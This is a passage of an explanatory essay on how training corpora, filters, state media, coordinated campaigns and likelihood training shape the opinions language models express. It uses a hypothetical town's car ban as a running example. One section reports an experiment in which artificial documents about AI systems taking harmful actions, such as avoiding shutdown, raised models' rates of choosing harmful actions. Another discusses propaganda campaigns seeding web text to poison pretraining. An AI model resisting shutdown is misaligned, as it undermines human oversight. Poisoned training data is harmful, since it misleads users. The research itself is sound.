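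The prolific group also had different opinions. Of its members, 55 per cent described themselves as very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28 per cent of users who didn't tweet about politics. The platform has changed a lot since then, so these figures describe only that period.

Researchers who start by collecting posts can't learn much about people who don't post. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) therefore recruited people first and then watched who wrote. They admitted 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. In total, 331 of the participants wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 18 each and a maximum of 114. The other 189 wrote nothing, although they had all signed up for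 a study of political discussion.

People who stayed silent were more likely to find the discussions toxic and disrespectful. But among those who did comment, people with the same complaints wrote more, as did men and people interested in politics. In two of the communities, the researchers paid participants two dollars for each day on which they commented, which spread the comments somewhat more evenly. In two others, they reminded people to be civil, which made no detectable difference, perhaps because the comments were already mild. So w and n seem to depend on temperament and interest as well as on which side someone takes. The participants were mostly liberal and interested in politics, so the experiment can't show how silent people in the wider public differ from those who write.

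Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied whether opinions themselves affect who speaks. The title refers to a theory that people who believe they are outnumbered keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer and silences more of them. The study asked members of political forums on Reddit how likely they would be to post their view on a given topic. Members were not inclined to post in 72 per cent of cases when they thought most of the forum disagreed with them or was neutral, compared with 53 per cent when they thought most of it agreed. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis used 439 answers from only 58 people, who were describing what they would do in an imagined situation.

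The same researchers compared the political leaning of links shared on r/politics, a large forum for American political news, with that of its members. About 74 per cent of the links came from liberal outlets, but only 59 per cent of active members leaned liberal. The comparison is rough because the researchers classified links by news outlet, and conservatives sometimes link to liberal newspapers.

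In the field experiment, by contrast, commenters wrote more when they thought their opinion was further from the group's. Both results can be true if most people who feel outnumbered say nothing and a few write a great deal. A minority view would then reach the web mainly through its most determined supporters. Someone who read only the town's posts would learn much more about the 40 prolific opponents than about the other 360.

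*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 paper by Oswald, Schulz, Ralph Hertwig, David Lazer and Sebastian Stier, reports that a small minority produces most online political content across periods, platforms and cultures. Oswald and colleagues warn that both researchers and ordinary readers draw wrong conclusions about the silent majority. They suggest that platforms show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*. View counts would remind readers that a silent audience exists, but wouldn't show what that audience thinks.

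Readers seem to confuse the amount of text with the number of people behind it. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies. On average, participants guessed that about 41 per cent of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over an 18-month period, but only 3.1 per cent had. Participants in one study also guessed how much of all Reddit content came from the accounts that had posted such comments. But here their average answer was 38 per cent, close to the true figure of 33 per cent.

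The 3.1 per cent figure counts only accounts that posted a comment nine in ten readers would find severely toxic. With a threshold of five in ten, it rises to 33 per cent. Accounts that post constantly have more chances to write one such comment, which helps explain why this group produces so much text. Even so, participants estimated the volume of the group's text far more accurately than the number of its writers, and anyone who infers public opinion from a corpus risks the same error.

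### What people don't bother to write

Counting each author once would still not show what is typical, because people write about what is notable and leave out what everybody expects. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

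Gordon and Van Durme attribute this mismatch to a norm of conversation. People try to tell others things they don't already know and might find interesting. They mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, because many pencils are yellow. What gets left out depends on the kind of writing, so a sports page and a financial newspaper omit different things.

The same bias affects opinions. An opponent of the car ban who parks easily 300 days a year and once spends an hour looking for a space will probably post about that hour. Views that nearly everyone shares may hardly appear. If 990 residents think people should be allowed to walk in the town centre and ten disagree, most of the text on the subject may come from the ten. Capping posts per author doesn't help much, because the bias affects what each author chooses to write about.

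A careful reader can correct for some of this mismatch. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Language models can apparently make similar inferences. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Larger models such as GPT-3 did much better than smaller ones, coming closer to human judgments instead of repeating the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name. Common opinions are harder to infer than common colours. A resident who writes "unlike most people here, I oppose the ban" gives evidence about the majority, but people are often wrong about what their neighbours think.

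### What crawlers collect

Studies of Reddit and Twitter measure how people behave on those sites, not what training corpora contain. The corpora may include little of what people post there, because most large open ones come mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and many sites block crawlers.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined about 182,000 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected public comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They estimated that only about 7 per cent of pages with ordinary comments would pass the filters of a modern corpus. If the 40 opponents mostly write in the comments under the local newspaper's articles, little of their writing may reach a model.

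Much of what crawlers collect comes from organisations. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creator. About three quarters belonged to organisations and a quarter to individuals, most commonly people in creative and media jobs. Counting each website's creator once would therefore give a chain of garages the same weight as a person, and the people counted would not be a random sample of the public.

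A corpus can also contain far more text from some sites than from others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) analysed OpenWebText, an open copy of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI had gathered web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. One per cent of the web domains in the copy supplied 75 per cent of its documents, and the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets. Reddit users' votes determined which pages were included, but journalists wrote most of the text.

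The amount of text also varies by region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) linked pages in two large open corpora to regions and cultural topics. Every region had some text on every topic, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100.

### Whose writing filters keep

Crawled text contains so many menus, privacy notices and duplicates that developers have to filter it. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a program to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Text that resembled the first group counted as high quality and was more likely to stay in the corpus.

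Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, but each difference was small. Average quality scores were one percentage point higher where homes cost twice as much, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the school characteristics together explained 14 per cent of the variation in scores.

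Subject and style mattered more. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points. The filter would probably score a consultant's report on the car ban higher than a resident's account of getting her mother to the doctor. It didn't select for accuracy either, since it gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets.

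Lucy and colleagues found that other filters also removed pages largely according to topic. One set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 19 per cent of pages from legal websites and 47 per cent of those from women's fashion websites. The same rules varied much less by region of the world, removing between 26 and 31 per cent of pages. However, filters meant to keep only English text sometimes removed English pages from places where people mix English with other languages.

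Newer filters select different kinds of text. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the open corpus FineWeb-Edu favours educational material. Another corpus, DCLM, uses a filter trained on answers to instructions and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These filters may suit models that have to pass exams or answer questions, but a resident's complaint about parking doesn't resemble the text they favour.

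*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters, including recent ones, on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Most filters were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans. An automatic classifier identified African American Language in 0.03 per cent of documents in FineWeb, but in only 0.0009 per cent in the more strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu. The absolute figures are unreliable, because native speakers found no features of African American Language in more than half of the texts they checked from those it identified. The roughly thirtyfold gap between the corpora is harder to dismiss, because the same classifier produced both figures.

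Developers also use filters to remove offensive text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. Two people are too few to settle what belongs in a corpus, but the result suggests that some filters remove a lot of harmless text about particular groups.

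All this evidence concerns places, dialects, topics and the people a text mentions. It doesn't show how filters treat opposing views on the same question. To find that out, researchers would have to label each document by the position it takes.

Filters can also hide earlier distortions. Suppose the town's supporters mostly write like planners and its opponents mostly write like people talking to a friend, so a filter keeps half of the supporters' posts and a tenth of the opponents'. That leaves 300 posts for the ban and 236 against, so opponents have 44 per cent of the remaining text, close to their 40 per cent share of the population. This match is a coincidence, and on a question where the same camps write one post per resident, the filter would leave opponents with only 12 per cent of the text.

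### Institutions and state media

The 40 prolific opponents are ordinary residents. Institutions can influence a corpus far more because they employ writers and other publications repeat what they say. Some governments can also prevent their critics from publishing.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of this effect. They first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for documents that shared sequences of words with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 per cent, so the corpus-wide average greatly understates the state's share of text on the subjects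 the state cares about most.

Some of the matches were on non-government websites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same wording passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general conversation. Text from one government press office can therefore appear in a corpus as the work of thousands of authors, and limiting the number of documents from each website would remove only some of that text.

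In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models produced the expected ending 3 to 10 per cent of the time. The models completed phrases from general web text no more often.

To test cause and effect, the researchers then gave additional pretraining on state-coordinated news to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). After it trained on as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had less effect. Answers in other languages also shifted, most of all in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese.

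This is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers. But the model was trained on the 6,400 documents together, after its main training, whereas in ordinary pretraining they would be scattered among billions of others. The experiment therefore can't show how much the 1.64 per cent changes a commercial model.

Two further studies asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing the original language of each, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The difference also appeared with questions from real users, and with questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages. State media is a plausible cause, but Chinese speakers may also write more favourably about their government for other reasons, and companies may train their models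 differently in different languages.

Finally, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. In countries with less free media, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. There was little difference in countries with very free media. The researchers describe this result as correlational, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many other ways. The studies are more convincing together than any one is alone. State text is in the corpora, commercial models have memorised some of it, and adding more of it to an open model moves the answers in the expected direction.

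For a developer who wants to mirror a population, government control of publishing is a worse problem than a few people posting too much. Text published under that control is weak evidence of whether people agree with the government. Accounting for people who stay silent wouldn't be enough, because those who do write may not say what they believe.

### Coordinated campaigns

A newspaper or government ministry usually publishes under its own name, though copies may omit the name. A coordinated campaign tries to make one source look like many independent ones, and some campaigns now flood the web with text partly in the hope that models will learn from it.

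The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language items by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These are a tiny fraction of an archive that adds about two billion items with each release, but they could matter on narrow subjects that few other people write about.

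DFRLab expects the material to skew future models. Its evidence shows only that the text was available to developers who use Common Crawl, and they may filter it out before training. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned much from the Pravda network, because most of the items were newer than the model it used. It did test the model on text from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and couldn't get the model to reproduce any of it.

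Campaigns can also distort a count of authors, even though counting authors instead of posts corrected the influence of the 40 prolific opponents. If a company that wants the town to ban cars invents 500 residents who each write one post in favour, the count becomes 1,100 for the ban and 400 against, or 73 per cent support. A survey that sampled from the town's list of residents would still find 60 per cent support, because the invented residents aren't on the list.

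## What likelihood training reproduces

The town's residents favour the car ban by 600 to 400, but only 600 of their 2,960 posts support it, because a few opponents write so many. Pretraining a model on those posts pushes it towards the posts' split of about 20/80 rather than the residents' 60/40. This follows from simple mathematics, though real models match it only roughly.

### The loss and its minimum

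During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus.

To see what this does to opinions, suppose each post expresses one view, and let q(v) be the probability that the model writes a post expressing view v. The probability of a whole post is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so a model with the right probability for every next piece also writes each kind of post as often as it occurs. If t(v) is again the view's share of the corpus, the average loss is

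L = −Σ t(v) ln q(v), summed over every view v.

A model that matches the residents favours the ban 60 per cent of the time. Its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511, on each of the 600 posts for the ban and −ln 0.4, or 0.916, on each of the 2,360 posts against it. Its average loss per post is 0.834.

| Model | Probability of favouring the ban | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the posts | 20.3% | 0.504 |
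| Divides evenly | 50% | 0.693 |
| Matches the residents | 60% | 0.834 |
| Nearly always opposes the ban | 1% | 0.941 |

Suppose the evenly divided model moves one percentage point of probability from the supporters' view to the opponents'. The opponents' posts become more likely, which lowers the average loss by about 0.016, and the supporters' posts become less likely, which raises it by about 0.004. The loss therefore falls overall, and it keeps falling with further moves in the same direction until the model's probabilities match each side's share of the posts. At that point, the two effects of another one-point move cancel out, at about 0.010 each.

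The same result holds for any number of views. The loss of a model with probabilities q exceeds the loss at t by Σ t(v) ln(t(v)/q(v)). Because ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ t(v) ln(q(v)/t(v)) is at most Σ q(v) − Σ t(v), which is at most 0. The excess is the negative of this sum, so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when q = t.

Likelihood training therefore penalises both kinds of neutrality whenever the corpus is lopsided. In the town, an even split raises the loss per post by 0.189 above the minimum, and matching the residents raises it by 0.330. A model that always gave the posts' majority view would have an infinite loss, since it would assign the 600 other posts a probability of 0. Pretraining fits the model to the texts themselves, which are one of the reference populations a developer might choose.

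The loss also doesn't depend on who wrote a text or why. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Pretraining on such data trains a model to predict a government's articles in the same way as any other text. This is consistent with the finding by Waight and colleagues that extra state-coordinated news shifts a model's answers.

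### How a prompt selects the writers

A language model only gives probabilities for what follows a particular beginning, or context. It has no separate setting for its opinion of cars, so the calculation above applies to each context separately. For a context c, the loss is smallest when q(v | c) = t(v | c), where t(v | c) is the view's share among texts that begin with c. The 20/80 split is an average over all the ways the posts begin.

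*Steerable by Design* (2026) sets out the consequence with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the text so far which source it came from. Applied to opinions, the formula is

q(v | c) = Σ q(v | c, f) q(f | c), summed over every source f.

Suppose the town's corpus also includes newspaper columns, and 70 per cent of them favour the ban, compared with 20 per cent of forum posts. If a prompt is equally likely to come from either source, the model's continuation favours the ban 45 per cent of the time. If the prompt contains a few slangy sentences that make a forum 95 per cent likely to be the source, the figure falls to 22.5 per cent. If it has a headline and byline that make the newspaper 95 per cent likely, the figure rises to 67.5 per cent. All three figures are correct predictions of the corpus, given the prompt.

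In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of putting a website's address before a prompt. They compared an ordinary model of 1.6 billion parameters with one that had seen each document's address during the first 90 per cent of its training. Wikipedia's address made the text of both models less toxic, and the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. That model also answered 60.9 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, but 53.6 per cent after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Suitable addresses raised the ordinary model's average test score by only 0.1 points. So a base model learns some differences between sources without seeing their addresses in training, but adding an address to its prompt only weakly elicits them.

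The wording of a question affects the political opinions a model expresses, as well as its toxicity and common sense. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), contested terms changed how strongly models supported a policy, and in some cases which side they supported. When a question contained a political assumption, the answers of all seven models in the main analysis moved towards it. One would expect this from a model that had learned what people who use one side's vocabulary usually say next.

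Context also explains why a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to a model's answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing from each of 96 categories. In only 14 categories, the most popular answer was also the one that appears most often in text. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers in the vegetable category were "potato". On average, the most popular answer made up 63 per cent of the answers in a category, compared with 12 per cent if models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency.

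People write about potatoes for many reasons other than being asked to name a vegetable. The loss rewards matching how often an answer follows that question, which a count of words doesn't measure. The panel also included post-trained models, whose answers may be more concentrated for other reasons. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) adds that the right probability for a word can depend on the request. A model asked to continue a text should give each word a probability close to its frequency in similar text, but a model asked for the most frequent completion should give that completion a probability close to 1.

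The town's posts are a poor guide for the same reason. Few of them begin with a resident asking an assistant whether cars should be banned. The most similar texts in a large corpus may be advice columns and interviews, where opinion could divide quite differently. If the corpus contains an article about a survey of residents, a model could complete "According to the survey, the share in favour is" with 60 per cent while generating forum posts that mostly oppose the ban.

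### Impartial prose as one of the styles

A defender of pretraining could reply that the corpus also contains impartial writing. Encyclopedias, briefing papers and some newspaper articles set out both sides of a dispute. Since the model has learned to write like them, a user who wants an impartial answer can ask for one.

The reply is right that a model can write impartially, but someone has to choose a prompt that makes it do so. Suppose the local newspaper published 40 balanced articles about the ban, bringing the town's corpus to 3,000 texts. With no clue about the source, the model that minimises the loss writes a balanced text 1.3 per cent of the time, opposes the ban 78.7 per cent of the time and supports it 20 per cent of the time. Minimising the loss doesn't favour a prompt for a balanced article over one for an angry post.

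A model also learns how to balance an encyclopedia article from the encyclopedias in its training corpus. If they give the ban's opponents a quarter of the space, the best prediction of a new article does too. That might count as due weight if the encyclopedias followed reliable sources, but it isn't equal treatment.

Style is hard to separate from content. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) examined models trained with labels for the topic and format of each document. When the researchers strengthened the effect of the labels for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, one model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because of "his taste in makeup". Similarly, a model asked for the tone of an official briefing may also express the opinions of people who write official briefings.

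Evidence from requests for neutrality supports the same conclusion. Amayuelas and colleagues found that wording had a large effect even when they removed chance from the models' choice of words. The models they tested had been through post-training, and their failures can't all come from pretraining. Still, the word "neutral" in a prompt evidently doesn't specify one fixed position.

### Limits of data and model size

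The minimum of the loss describes an ideal model with enough data and capacity. Even huge corpora don't have enough data, because almost any passage longer than a few sentences occurs only once. The text that follows that one occurrence supports one view or the other, so the corpus has no split between views after that passage for the model to copy. The model has to generalise from similar passages, and the formula doesn't determine which passages are similar.

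A model may also fail to learn a small part of its corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture or less, but got about 80 per cent of the facts right at 40 per cent. Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20 per cent, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

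Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, so it minimizes its average loss by storing whatever reduces loss most for the space it takes. A rare fact abruptly becomes worth storing once its frequency passes a threshold, which is lower for larger models. Deleting some of the biographies at random also helped, because each remaining one then appeared more often.

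*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained on ordinary corpora also recalled facts more reliably the more often those facts appeared in the training text. This correlation held in every language the paper examined, but the paper did not test it with an experiment.

If models learn opinions the way they learn facts, they won't express rare opinions in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. A small model might never learn that five residents want to ban bicycles, and would then express that view less often than it appears in the corpus. It might also learn nothing specific about the town and answer from what people wrote about other towns. Today's largest models have much more capacity, but their training corpora also contain many more disputes than one town's.

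### Political stances in corpora and models

Researchers can test the theory on real models only if the developer has published the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three such model families whose corpora don't overlap. They drew a random sample of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding the code and mathematics sections. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of them breaking ties.

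| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 7B, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 7B, last stage of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

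Only about one document in 20 leaned left or right, and 62 to 72 per cent of those leaned left. The true left-leaning share may be higher, because on a test set of American news articles the classifiers found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, mostly mistaking the rest for neutral. The researchers also counted articles by the known leaning of their news outlets in the three corpora for which they had web addresses, and again found more from the left. OLMo's post-training data contained less political text but leaned further left, with left-to-right ratios of 6.28 and 4.46.

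These ratios partly reflect what each side writes about. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents does not necessarily contain twice as much text supporting the left's position on a particular question.

The last column of the table comes closer to testing that. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, Ceron and colleagues subtracted the number of training documents opposed to a policy from the number in favour and divided by the total. They then measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides, asking each one 2,160 times in different wordings. The average correlation between the documents' balance and the models' stances was 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with the data from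 a stage of its training. Three of those pairings involved post-training. The average for the four pretraining pairings in the table is 0.84.

This is good evidence that models and corpora lean in the same directions, and OLMo already leaned that way before post-training. But each correlation is based on only eight points. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. They also say the correlations don't prove that the text caused the stances.

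The four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The study's results therefore don't show whether a model reflects its own corpus or a pattern common to English web text in general.

A high correlation also doesn't show that q equals t. If a corpus leaned 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 towards three policies and a model leaned 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1, although the model was three times as one-sided as the corpus. Adding the same amount to each of the model's stances wouldn't lower the correlation either. A test of the theory would have to compare the size of the stances as well as their order.

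### Survey respondents or training data

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) uses both training text and opinion polls, which Ceron and colleagues did not have, for 32 cases before the United States Supreme Court. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the ruling. One case concerned whether states could prohibit religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court ruled that they could not, and 53.6 per cent of respondents agreed, including 77.4 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats.

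Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". The language model Llama 3 70B rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned the average rating into a probability of agreeing with the court. They also put each case to eight post-trained models 30 times.

The two versions of OLMo are the most informative, because they are the only models in the study that were trained on exactly the corpus examined, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with the corpus at 0.63 and 0.57. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with the views of the American public, and a test designed for overlapping comparisons confirmed that both were closer to the corpus than to the survey groups. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation between cases.

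The results for the other models are less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated with an approximation of its training corpus at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, which are too close to distinguish. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public. The multilingual BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora, perhaps because its opinions came from text in other languages. GPT-4o was significantly closer to three of the corpora than to the survey groups, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data, so the result may mean only that most large collections of web text have similar leanings.

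The measure of the corpus is also rough. An average rating of 3 becomes a probability of 0.5 whether every document is lukewarm or half strongly support the ruling and half strongly oppose it, yet training on those two corpora would produce very different models. People who checked 80 of the documents agreed fairly well with Llama's ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but Llama was also one of the eight models tested. If it misread a case in the same way when rating the documents and when being tested, it would appear closer to its corpus than it was.

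### Experiments that change the text

To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to change how often a claim appears in a corpus and train a model on the result. Correlations can't separate that effect from everything else that models and corpora share.

The cleanest test of the theory is Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that simply matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. In one version, the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. A model with 86 million parameters then gave the correct solutions 48.8 per cent of the probability, or 49.3 per cent when both solutions were equally long. In models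 with up to 3 billion parameters, the figure stayed between 49 and 51 per cent.

When the errors followed no pattern, the correct solution got more than its share. The excess remained when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct solution's share of the text | Its share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

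Models can match the frequencies of answers in their training data almost exactly when both answers are consistent, but they favour a consistent answer over scattered ones. Krestnikov first thought this was because consistent answers are easier to compress, then withdrew that explanation when further tests failed to support it. Among the exceptions was a consistent false rule that changed only a single multiplication. Models favoured the correct answer over it, at 55.6 per cent.

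Unlike a mathematics problem, a dispute about whether cleaner air is worth a longer walk has no correct answer that follows from general rules. Still, by analogy, a camp that repeats one standard argument might keep its share of a model's output, while people with many unrelated objections lose some of theirs. An organised campaign would then have an advantage beyond the number of its posts.

When a wrong rule is more common in the training data than the right one, the model also gives the wrong rule's answer the higher probability on most problems. In a very small model, this happened in 72 per cent of comparisons when the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. These percentages measure how often the false answer was more probable, not by how much. A model that copied the frequencies perfectly would give the false answer the higher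 probability every time, because the false rule was always more common.

Results are less regular when a model has already learned something. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 facts, written in styles from social media to academic prose.

| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
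|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of false answers rose with the share of false statements in the new training text but stayed below it. Part of the gap comes from answers that matched neither version, which typically made up 25 to 35 per cent of the total. The models had also learned the true facts in their original pretraining, so the new text was only a fraction of what they had seen on the subject. A model kept giving the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switched quickly to the false one.

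The strength of the effect also varies between models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained pretrained models further on 40 sentences about each of a set of people and varied how unevenly the sentences linked them to particular keywords. The more frequent link grew stronger in all nine training runs, but the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. The same posts about the car ban could therefore shift one company's model much more than another's.

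In the largest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues changed the text from the beginning of pretraining to test whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems make models more likely to misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added roughly 1 per cent of artificial documents. One model's documents described AI systems taking harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down, while another's described AI systems declining to take such actions.

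Without the added documents, a model chose the harmful action in 45 per cent of test questions. Documents about misbehaviour raised this to 51 per cent, and those about good behaviour lowered it to 9 per cent. On related questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate stayed at 40 per cent with the documents about misbehaviour and fell to 6 per cent with those about good behaviour.

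Equal amounts of text thus had very different effects. Each question had about 2,800 artificial documents describing similar situations, probably more than the original corpus contained about the same dilemma. If the model had matched how often AI systems misbehave in such situations in its training text, the documents about misbehaviour should have pushed its own rate far above 51 per cent. One possible reason they didn't is that the test prompts addressed the model as an AI assistant, and it may draw on different text in that context than it would for a film plot or a research paper.

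### An experiment that would settle the question

These experiments vary frequency, but none measures how a view's share of the answers on a question of value changes as its share of the training text goes from 0 to 100%. A better experiment would use invented disputes, so that no model had already been trained on them and neither side was correct.

Researchers could write documents about 500 imaginary towns, each with its own dispute, and vary one side's share of the documents from 5 to 95 per cent across the towns. With all the documents in one corpus, a single pretraining run would produce the whole curve. Using one run matters because each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The towns should also differ in how many documents they have, whether a side repeats one argument or offers many, and whether its views appear in forum posts or newspapers. Repeating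 the run with models of several sizes would show how much the results depend on capacity.

The researchers would then put the same question to the base model many times for each town, in several contexts, and plot q against t. If the points lay along the diagonal, the model would express views about as often as they appear in its training text, as the theory predicts. If the points formed an S-shaped curve, with minority views below the diagonal and majority views above it, pretraining itself would exaggerate majorities. If the curve changed with the context, the corpus-wide share would predict little, and a developer would need to know how views were split in each kind of source.

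The same models could also test whether asking for impartial prose is enough to get it. The researchers would request a balanced account of each dispute and measure how much space each side received and how well its case was argued. If a side's treatment stayed the same whether it had written 5 or 95 per cent of the documents, the request would have removed the effect of its share of the corpus. If its treatment improved as its share rose, the model would still favour the side that had written more, even when asked for balance.

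## Whether later training and sampling settings can restore either kind of neutrality

A base model trained on the town's posts opposes the car ban about 80 per cent of the time, but an assistant built on it may answer very differently. The company first trains the model further, then chooses how the program picks each next piece of text. Both steps tend to concentrate the output on a few common answers. This makes the assistant worse at mirroring the town's views, though it can make it more impartial if the most common answer is a balanced one.

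### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes the choice among possible outputs more or less concentrated on the likeliest. If the model gives view v the probability q(v), then at temperature T the program expresses it with probability

q_T(v) = q(v)^(1/T) ÷ Σ q(u)^(1/T), summed over every view u.

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The opponents' 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the supporters' 0.2 becomes 0.04, so the opponents' share is 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 94 per cent.

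| Temperature | For the ban | Against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
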